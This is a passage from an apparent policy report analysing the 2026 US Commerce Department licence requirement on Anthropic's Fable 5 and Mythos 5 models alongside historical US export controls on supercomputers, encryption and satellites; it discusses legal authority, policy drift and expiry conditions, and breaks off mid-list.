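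The release matched the reason Anthropic had given in April, because the public got the model without its most dangerous skills and the less guarded version stayed restricted. But Anthropic judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough, and it stood to earn money if they were. It did use outside testers, and reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic also accepted from the start that some attempts would succeed, and the dispute that followed was largely about how much failure to tolerate.

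### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a private "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied "until further notice" and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

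According to Anthropic, the government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons nor its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine the two powers Lutnick had cited. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets them out:

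- The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- BIS's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

These citations are the closest thing to a stated purpose, but the order reached much further than they suggest. A hospital in France and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices each needed a licence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for restricting every foreigner in the world on those grounds. Officials could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a front company in any country. BIS had used similar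 reasoning about military-civil fusion to justify restricting every buyer in China.

The word "interim" implies that the requirement would end, but the letter gave no date or condition for ending it. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick what "specific criteria" he would use to rescind the requirement and who would decide. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard.

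### A running service as an export

Earlier AI controls covered things a buyer could hold or copy, such as chips and, under the abandoned Diffusion Rule, model weights. A Fable 5 user receives only answers from Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown concludes that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that BIS had never treated access to one as an export. Treating access as an export went against BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing.

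The legal case depends on what the government was controlling, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities. A control on the weights would be the easiest to defend, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so it would mainly bind foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the problem. A control on dangerous answers might also be lawful, because export law covers information necessary for making or using controlled items such as tools for cyberattacks. The government could justify a ban on all foreign access only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the fact in dispute.

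Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on foreigners inside the United States. Sharing technology with them counts as an export (a "deemed export") only if a company "releases" it to them, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The government's best counterargument rests on distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay replies that BIS does not count giving a foreigner an ordinary program's machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that risk doesn't make sharing the code a release, the risk of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model a release either.

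An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement a week later. Short-lived orders are hard to challenge in court because the government can issue and withdraw them before a judge can rule.

Officials can also control a service more finely than a chip, because Anthropic can cut off or restore a customer's access within hours. Reddie sees officials moving from asking what a model is to asking who may use it and for what, which makes the companies gatekeepers. It also lets the government negotiate access customer by customer.

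### From a ban on foreigners to a list of approved Americans

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He cited "significant progress" in talks and said he had found the safeguards appropriate. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted, and according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, the remaining requirements were again to last "until further notice".

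Americans had never legally needed a licence, but Anthropic had withdrawn the models from everyone, so the annex became in practice a list of which American organisations could use Mythos 5. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back before the public version, presumably because officials could name its users.

Four days later Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the company's safeguards extremely strong.

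Lutnick also recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models" (The Indian Express, 2026). Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw the letter, report that the department could reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

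### Do the commitments outlast the reason for the order?

The order responded to a weakness in one model's safeguards, which Anthropic had closed by 30 June, but the promise about future models has no stated end. Lutnick did not say what would count as a breach. Spencer Fane points out that the exact terms remain undisclosed, and that Anthropic has no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal before the requirement returns.

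Anthropic's version is more specific. Before broadly releasing a model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will let government partners test the model and its safeguards. It will report serious bypasses of those safeguards quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic was already doing much of this. It had worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years, and it had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in statute. It may therefore have given up little that it wanted to keep. But the testing had been voluntary, and after 30 June Anthropic could not stop it without risking another licence requirement.

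When the licence requirement ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the US organisations that the government had approved on 26 June. Although nobody needed a licence any longer, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on returning the model to its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

Whether the order's goals drifted in 18 days depends on which aspect of it one examines. Its breadth isn't evidence of drift, because it was very broad from the first day. The clearer change was in what the government got out of it. An order that cited foreign military intelligence ended in an arrangement about how one American company releases its products. Gokkoyun (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, wording that describes product regulation and doesn't mention foreigners. He made the change in letters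 that the public learned about mainly from the press.

This fits the definition of drift reasonably well, but there is some doubt because officials did not state their purpose. If they had wanted a say over releases from the start, the purpose never changed.

### The arguments about speed and secrecy

Defenders of the order describe it as a last resort. According to Rozenshtein's summary of the account given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious bypass, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". If Sacks's account is right, a public rulemaking would have left a dangerous product on sale for months, and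 attackers would have learned how to use the bypass from any published details.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the process before a House committee in July. He denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said the government had assessed the risks itself. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said BIS did not need their agreement to issue an "is informed" letter (S&P Global, 2026).

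Anthropic disputed the danger. In its tests, several weaker models, including some from competitors, could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. That is hard to reconcile with an aim of keeping those abilities from foreign intelligence services.

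Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon made the order look more like punishment. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk in March. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. His reaction doesn't prove that the Commerce Department meant to punish Anthropic, but without published criteria, outsiders couldn't rule it out.

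The speed of the order also hurt foreign users. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, observe that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They conclude that access to frontier models has become part of national cyber defence and that Washington can withdraw it within days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the order showed the administration's own programme for exporting American AI was "no longer relevant" to its decision makers.

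Speed was easiest to justify in the first few days, when officials could not know how far the bypass went. Secrecy about the technique also made sense until Anthropic had blocked it. Neither speed nor secrecy explains why the department could not say what would end the order. Attackers would have learned almost nothing from a sentence such as "this requirement ends when government testers confirm that the reported technique no longer works." Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a trusted process for assessing such risks and proportionate remedies for addressing them.

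### Review before release

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. He had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The final version was scaled back, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR.

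*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that its section on the scheme does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

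The order limits each review to 30 days, but the scheme itself has no expiry date, and the order has no clause providing for its own review. Outsiders will also struggle to see whether its scope grows, because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones the order covers. The public might never know if the NSA lowered the threshold, whereas the TPP limits in BIS's chip rules are public.

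Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as "voluntary in form". But when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler warned in testimony that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that ignores the order's path. Export controls would then be the penalty for declining a voluntary domestic review. Congress gave BIS its powers to control exports, so this use of them would be a good example of conversion.

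Passing a review may not protect a developer either. US and British officials had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, in a story carried by the Miami Herald, that the US government had approved the launch. The Commerce Department restricted the model three days later.

OpenAI accepted limits without a public order. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it had held back the full launch at the government's request. It called this a "short-term step" and expected broader availability within weeks. Meanwhile, it was working with officials on a repeatable process for later models. Sam Altman, its chief executive,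 supported extensive safety testing but said he did not like the government picking customers.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 the government's attention moved from the release of models to the research that companies do with them. The NSA reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their work on breaking cryptography. According to heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the request would allow such research only in tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency, so it was closer to a limit on who does the work than to a halt.

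On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the findings to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

The companies did not announce a pause. They argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries", which AFP took as apparent confirmation that their tests were continuing (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). However, Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that they restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and added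 safeguards against customers using their models to develop new attacks. Such safeguards may also obstruct honest cryptographers. Anthropic found in June that its new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had been more open. After using Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, it told the designers, shared advance copies with the government and then published full papers, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. A reasonable explanation for the greater caution in December is that breaking a proposal harms far fewer people than breaking something already in use.

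Neither heise nor AFP mentions a date or event that would end the NSA's request. The request could reasonably end once the important systems have moved to post-quantum cryptography, as the government wants everyone to do. These newer standards rely on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses, so publishing the weaknesses would then do much less damage, although messages that adversaries had already recorded might still be exposed. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

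## Earlier US controls on computers, encryption and satellites

In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and argued with American companies over the policy. That decade it also controlled computer exports based on the computers' speed, and Congress put commercial satellites back on the munitions list. These cases are old enough to show how long a technology control can last after the reasons for it weaken, and what eventually leads the government to loosen it.

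### The computer limits of the 1990s

The Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of TPP, and required a licence to export machines above a set score. According to the White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001), the policy announced in 1995 was meant to limit the computing power that potential adversaries and countries of proliferation concern could buy, and to let American manufacturers compete where the risks were low.

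From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies needed no licence, while Iran, North Korea and a few others could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument concerned tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, record these limits for civilian buyers there:

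| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

Military buyers faced lower limits, starting at 2,000 MTOPS in 1996, until officials merged the two in 2000. Over the whole period the limit rose by a factor of

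190,000 ÷ 195 ≈ 974

which means that it doubled about once a year. Four of the seven increases came in the 18 months from July 1999 to January 2001.

### How the limit reached ordinary machines

When officials chose 2,000 MTOPS, few businesses owned computers that fast. By 1999 a desktop with Intel's Pentium III processor scored about 1,300, and Intel expected to sell chips above 5,000 the following year, according to the Arms Control Association. Hundreds of thousands of small and medium-sized firms were about to buy machines with several such processors, which would exceed the old limit. By 2004 most new desktops scored between 6,000 and 12,000, at least 30 times the score that defined a high performance computer in 1992.

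According to a White House fact sheet from August 2000, which the Acronym Institute reprinted, ordinary processors had become 16 times as fast since the 1995 decision took effect. That is four doublings in about four and a half years, or one every 14 months.

Some thresholds went unchanged because officials overlooked them. One licensing procedure exempted controlled computers of 500 MTOPS or less. The exemption had no effect once the general control started at 2,000 MTOPS, but the figure remained because officials "repeatedly overlooked" it, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). An anti-terrorism entry on the control list still began at 6 MTOPS in 2006, roughly the performance of a 1985 Intel 386 processor. BIS converted that limit to its new unit and kept it.

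Buyers could also combine machines that were each below the limit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) that people had built clusters of readily available computers with a combined score of about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000.

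### What the auditors found

The 1996 limits relied heavily on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) found that the study gave no empirical evidence for its claim that such computers had become uncontrollable. The study also did not assess what countries of concern could do with the machines, although that was part of its task. It put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, but officials set the military limit at 2,000 and could not tell GAO why.

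Later justifications had similar gaps. The president's August 2000 report to Congress discussed 22 military uses of computers, but a government-sponsored study that officials had used for it listed 172 uses that ran on machines up to the new limit.

To support the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, the administration predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten companies. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys made one. The forecast had come from the industry, and senior Commerce officials said the department lacked the resources to formally assess foreign supply. Defense officials told GAO that the limit was based on the market and the government's ability to enforce it, not on what an adversary could do with the machines. Computers at or below the new limit met 98 per cent of the Defense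 Department's military computing needs. An Energy Department report had concluded in 2001 that 10,000 MTOPS would already be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers.

The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but thought the auditors had missed the main point. It argued that weapons designers could link uncontrolled computers and wait slightly longer for an answer, and that America's own weapons laboratories were moving to clusters. But a Defense Department study found in October 2001 that clusters did not match the performance of stand-alone machines. The State Department was right about the trend, since clusters of ordinary processors became the usual way to build a supercomputer. But its argument was a reason to abolish the limit, not to set it at 190,000 rather than 85,000.

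Raising an outdated limit is normally adaptation, but in this case the justification for the controls drifted, because their military purpose gradually stopped determining the limit. Officials conceded in the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) that there was "no definitive line" between levels of computing power that were useful to armed forces and those that were not. An MTOPS limit could therefore show which exports the government thought it could stop, but not which were dangerous. Officials kept describing the controls in terms of military risk while industry forecasts set the limits.

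### Notice, waiting periods and a failed repeal

Congress tightened the rules on supercomputer exports in November 1997 after reports that Russia and China had acquired American supercomputers for military research, including work at nuclear weapons laboratories (Arms Control Association, *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*, 1997). An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million over 17 computers sent to a Russian weapons laboratory.

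Under the new law, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of five agencies objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could change the notice level, but only after reporting to Congress on whether foreign suppliers sold comparable machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect national security. He then had to wait 180 days.

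At the pace of the late 1990s, processors became about 35 per cent faster during the six-month wait. The White House asked Congress to shorten it to a month, and in October 2000 Congress set it at 60 days. Podesta explained in the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001) that the six-month wait had put the government's reviews on a six-month cycle. The wait applied to the notice level rather than to every licensing limit. In July 1999, the licence limit for civilian buyers rose immediately to 12,300, but exporters still had to give notice above 2,000 until February 2000.

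The reporting duty gave Congress and GAO something to examine, but it did little to improve the government's reasoning and did not stop any new limit from taking effect. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's 2006 report again failed to address the three subjects fully.

By January 2001, after a review lasting more than a year, the Clinton administration had concluded that there was no effective way to control computer hardware and that it would prefer to remove most of the limits. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told reporters there was no longer a national security reason to maintain them except against embargoed countries. The 1997 law still required a limit in MTOPS, so the administration raised the limit and asked Congress to repeal the requirement. The House rejected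 a repeal attempt in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

In December 2001 the European Union proposed removing the MTOPS limit from the Wassenaar Arrangement's common list. The United States refused, partly because US law required it to use MTOPS.

The statute made it easier to add countries to the list than to remove them. The president could add a country immediately but had to wait 120 days to remove one. He could not remove Russia or China at all, because the law barred the removal of any nuclear-weapon state outside NATO. It used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, a country that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, so China would have remained ineligible even if it had disarmed. The president also could not remove India, Pakistan or Israel, because they had not signed the treaty. Signing would have allowed him to remove them.

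Enforcement also had trouble keeping up with technology. The law originally required officials to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a tier 3 country. By January 2002 the backlog in China had reached about 700 checks, some for computers no longer advanced enough to be controlled. China had also obstructed inspections.

Experts had suggested ways to update the limit automatically. GAO describes a proposal from Sandia National Laboratory to set it at a multiple of the performance of one mass-produced processor. Another proposal was to control only computers fast enough to make the public list of the world's 500 fastest. An official objected that a limit based on sales would have no connection to national security, though much of the existing system also lacked that connection.

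In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a formula that counted only 64-bit arithmetic, and set the new limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops. For an ordinary computer, that meant 2.5 trillion such operations per second. In 2017 President Trump delegated to the Commerce secretary the duty to report on new limits. The 1997 provisions were still in the U.S. Code's title on *War and National Defense* in 2024, and Congress had named no event that would end them.

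### Encryption: from foreign intelligence to domestic policing

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States restricted encryption exports mainly so that the NSA could keep gathering intelligence from foreign communications, which would be harder if everyone abroad used strong encryption. From 1992 companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, but they needed a State Department license to export most stronger products, which counted as munitions.

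Domestic law enforcement then became a second purpose of the encryption controls. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government hold copies of the keys, so that police with a warrant could listen. Companies could legally sell encryption of any strength inside the United States, but many preferred to sell one product everywhere, so officials who decided what could be exported also influenced what Americans could buy.

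In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. His order allowed export controls that promoted "the development of a key recovery management infrastructure", a system that would let someone other than the user obtain the encryption key. For two years from January 1997, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they committed to developing key recovery.

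This is a good example of conversion. A spy agency benefits when foreigners use weak encryption, whereas being able to recover anyone's key helps the police even if the encryption is strong. Officials argued publicly for this new aim, but Congress never voted to require key recovery of Americans. The administration instead used its power over exports to pursue it.

The 40-bit limit also became stricter in practice without any amendment. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that could test about 90 billion keys a second, enough to try every 40-bit key in

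(1.1 × 10^12) ÷ (9 × 10^10) ≈ 12 seconds

A fixed limit on key length leaves exporters with products that protect their customers less and less.

The administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review. None of the stated conditions for lifting the control had been met, and the NSA still wanted to read foreign messages. But the control was achieving less abroad because foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and it had begun to cause problems at home. Online shops needed strong encryption, and many members of Congress supported bills to free exports. A federal appeals panel had also ruled in 1999 that the restrictions on publishing encryption source code violated free speech, although the court later withdrew that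 decision to rehear the case.

### Satellites: a list only Congress could change

By the end of 1996 the Clinton administration had moved commercial communications satellites from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. American companies often launched them on Chinese rockets, which were cheap but not always reliable. After failed launches, engineers from the satellite makers Loral and Hughes helped investigate the causes. Critics feared that advice on improving the rockets would also help China build better missiles. McLoughlin and Fergusson recount that the House set up the Cox Committee in 1998 to investigate allegations that the two companies might have transferred technology to China.

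In October 1998, before the committee reported, Congress ordered all satellites and related items back onto the munitions list, starting in March 1999. The president normally decides what belongs on that list, but he could not remove satellites without a new law.

The stated concern was that launches would give China missile technology, but the law also covered the sale of a satellite part to France. The law was this broad from the start, so its breadth is better evidence of poor drafting than of drift. It also required closer monitoring of foreign launches, which addressed the danger more directly.

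American companies' share of the world satellite market fell after 1999, but the decline doesn't show how much harm the export rules did, because telecommunications firms also cut orders after the stock market crash of 2000 and European manufacturers were improving. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, companies blamed the rules for about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, though companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to estimate high. Satellite sales by the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space are better evidence that buyers were avoiding the rules. The company advertised these satellites as free of parts on the American munitions list, and Chinese rockets could launch them.

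In 2009 Congress asked the Defense and State departments to assess the risks of changing the policy. Their report, published in April 2012, concluded that most communications satellites and some less capable imaging satellites could leave the munitions list without harming national security. It also recommended restoring the president's authority over the list. Congress did so in a defence act signed in January 2013, but kept a ban on exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. The main rule changes took effect in November 2014, more than 15 years after satellites returned to the munitions list.

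The new law narrowed the restriction to fit the 1998 concern more closely. China did nothing to bring about this change, and Congress did not loosen the restriction for China. The original act set no end date and no conditions for relaxing the controls, so reform had to wait until Congress asked for a study and then passed another law.

### What carries over to AI chips

Ordinary processors doubled in speed about every 14 months in the late 1990s, and the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 17 months. If BIS leaves its current thresholds unchanged, they will probably become outdated almost as quickly as the MTOPS limits did.

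The supply of high performance computers was also concentrated. In 1998 GAO found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market, with a few competitors in Japan, Germany and Britain, and that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The control still did not last, because manufacturers sold the processors inside these machines by the million and buyers could link ordinary computers together.

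AI chips are harder to replace in this way because so few companies make them, but buyers can still combine weaker products. The reported Chinese orders for more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards could show whether large numbers of cheaper chips can replace restricted ones.

The effect of controls also depends on how much computing a buyer needs. A weapons designer with a particular calculation to finish can use a slower machine if there is time, but an AI company trying to match its best rivals needs more computing as they advance. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows two to three and a half times a year. Chip controls may therefore hold back a commercial AI developer for longer than a weapons laboratory, even though BIS first justified them on military grounds.

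The choice of measure also complicates controls. In 2006 BIS stopped counting arithmetic on short numbers because counting it overstated a computer's scientific power by up to a factor of two. TPP includes such arithmetic because AI systems rely on it. Each formula suited its purpose, but a chip's score under one is a poor guide to its usefulness for the other kind of work. TPP already leaves out memory speed, as the H20 showed, and it could become a worse measure if AI developers come to depend on other properties that it doesn't measure.

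Encryption is a closer parallel for AI models than for chips, because anyone with a copy of a program or a model's weights can make another at almost no cost. A country that obtains one advanced chip still needs a factory to produce more.

The Clinton administration wanted to drop a control but could not, because Congress had written the measure into law. BIS can now change its chip thresholds without a waiting period, so it is less likely to be stuck with an obsolete number. But it also doesn't have to give Congress the kind of justification that let GAO discover that only one of ten companies was making the promised server.

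## What happened to restrictions written with an expiry date or an end condition

When Congress put satellites back on the munitions list in 1998, it set no end date, and loosening that restriction took more than 15 years. Other American controls and many international sanctions had an expiry date from the start, and some had conditions for lifting them. Governments usually renewed controls that were due to expire. Clear conditions for lifting a restriction have a better record, at least in sanctions, but governments sometimes kept a restriction for a new reason after the target had met the old condition.

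### Annual expiry under the 1979 Act

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the president restrict exports for national security or for foreign policy reasons, such as protesting another government's human rights abuses. Only the foreign policy controls expired automatically. According to the United States Code's *Foreign policy controls* (2015), each one lapsed after a year unless the president extended it, and no extension could exceed a year.

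Before each extension, he had to consult Congress and send it a report on the control's purpose, the alternatives he had tried and whether other countries sold similar goods. The law also set five tests:

- The control was likely to achieve its purpose, which negotiation could not.
- It fitted the rest of US policy towards the country.
- Other countries' reactions would not make it ineffective or counterproductive.
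- Its benefits outweighed the harm to American companies and to the country's reputation as a supplier.
- The United States could enforce it.

From 1985 the president could impose or extend a new control only if he determined that it passed all five tests. For controls already in force on 12 July 1985, he only had to consider the tests, so he could lawfully renew a control that failed all five.

The Act also contained something close to a condition for lifting the controls. The president had six months to persuade other supplier countries to adopt similar restrictions. If he failed, and the Commerce secretary found that the target could buy enough comparable goods elsewhere to make refusals pointless, the secretary had to approve licence applications for as long as that remained true. But the Commerce Department both ran the controls and decided whether the condition had been met.

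### How often a control lapsed

Restrictions with an expiry date or end condition were normally renewed. The one clear exception comes from 1987, when the Commerce Department's yearly report extended the existing foreign-policy controls "with one exception", according to GAO's *Export Control of Commercial Goods and Technology*.

The exception was probably the control on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union. White House papers filed with the National Security Council's *Report on Interagency Consultations* (1987) refer to a recent Commerce decision on such equipment and to plans to tell Moscow and human rights groups the outcome of that year's review. President Carter had imposed the control in 1978 after Soviet courts convicted several dissidents. The best known, Anatoly Shcharansky, was freed in February 1986. If this was the control that lapsed, it ended within a year of his release,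 which had resolved one of the original grievances, though American manufacturers had also long complained of losing sales.

The extensions continued for decades. In January 2009 the Commerce secretary extended every foreign-policy control then in force, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), which was asking for comments on the next round of extensions. The bureau made much the same request to exporters eight years later in *Effects of Extending Foreign Policy-Based Export Controls Through 2018* (2017).

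The reports to Congress satisfied the law without seriously testing the controls. GAO found that the 1986 report met the Act's requirements but explained little about enforcement or the alternatives to controls. According to GAO (1987), the 1987 report covered nine subjects for each control and discussed controls that were symbolic and largely unenforceable but served other foreign policy aims. Enforceability was one of Congress's five tests, yet the department could concede that a control was largely unenforceable and still renew it.

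GAO's *Administration Knowledge of Economic Costs of Foreign Policy Export Controls* concluded that requiring a more thorough study of the economic costs would not have changed decisions about these controls. It also found that public comments submitted after a control took effect gave officials little useful information. BIS has relied on such comments for its main chip rules.

The Act also had an expiry date, and Congress let it lapse in August 2001. The controls survived because the president declared a national emergency and renewed it every year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* (2010) still described renewing the Act as something Congress might consider. Meanwhile, BIS followed the annual procedure for foreign-policy controls "insofar as appropriate", so a legal deadline had become closer to a routine administrative practice.

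### What the 2018 Act changed

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 dropped annual expiry without replacing it. According to the United States Code, it repealed the part of the 1979 Act that contained the rule. The Commerce secretary must still report to Congress by 31 December each year on licensing times, how the controls affect threats to the United States, and other matters, but this clause only requires a review.

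This change probably matters for AI chips. BIS controls them for "regional stability", which it treated as a foreign policy reason under the old Act. In 1990 GAO warned that security-related controls of this kind were making the two categories harder to distinguish. Under the old rule, the October 2022 chip controls would probably have come up for renewal in October 2023. BIS would almost certainly have renewed them, since it widened them that month. But the government would have had to report to Congress on what the controls were for and whether China could buy comparable chips elsewhere, and GAO would have checked the report.

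### A lifting condition for the terrorism list

The 1979 Act did set conditions for lifting one group of restrictions. If the secretary of state found that a government had repeatedly supported terrorism, exporters needed a licence to send that country goods with military or terrorist uses. The president could cancel the finding by certifying to Congress that the country had promised not to support terrorism in future. He also had to certify either that it had supported none for six months, or that its leadership and policies had fundamentally changed and it no longer supported terrorism.

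The conditions for taking a country off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism allowed the president to remove it but did not require him to. The State Department acknowledged for years that it knew of no terrorist act sponsored by North Korea since the bombing of a South Korean airliner in 1987. The United States still kept North Korea on the list until October 2008, when it removed the country because of progress in talks on inspecting its nuclear programme. A restriction aimed at terrorism had become leverage over nuclear weapons, a clear case of conversion. The United States put North Korea back on the list in 2017.

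### The satellite-image software control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put an expiry date on at least one AI control. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) created a temporary series for items that seemed to need control but had no entry on the BIS list. An item stays in the series for one year. If BIS neither extends the control nor moves the item to a permanent entry, the item becomes "EAR99", the category for ordinary goods that exporters can usually ship without a licence.

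In January 2020 BIS used the series for software that trains a neural network to find objects, such as vehicles or houses, in satellite images and similar data. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and BIS reviewed applications case by case. The definition was narrow. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed to Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), the software had to do four things:

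- let a user mark examples of an object through a graphical interface;
- adjust those examples for scale, colour and rotation;
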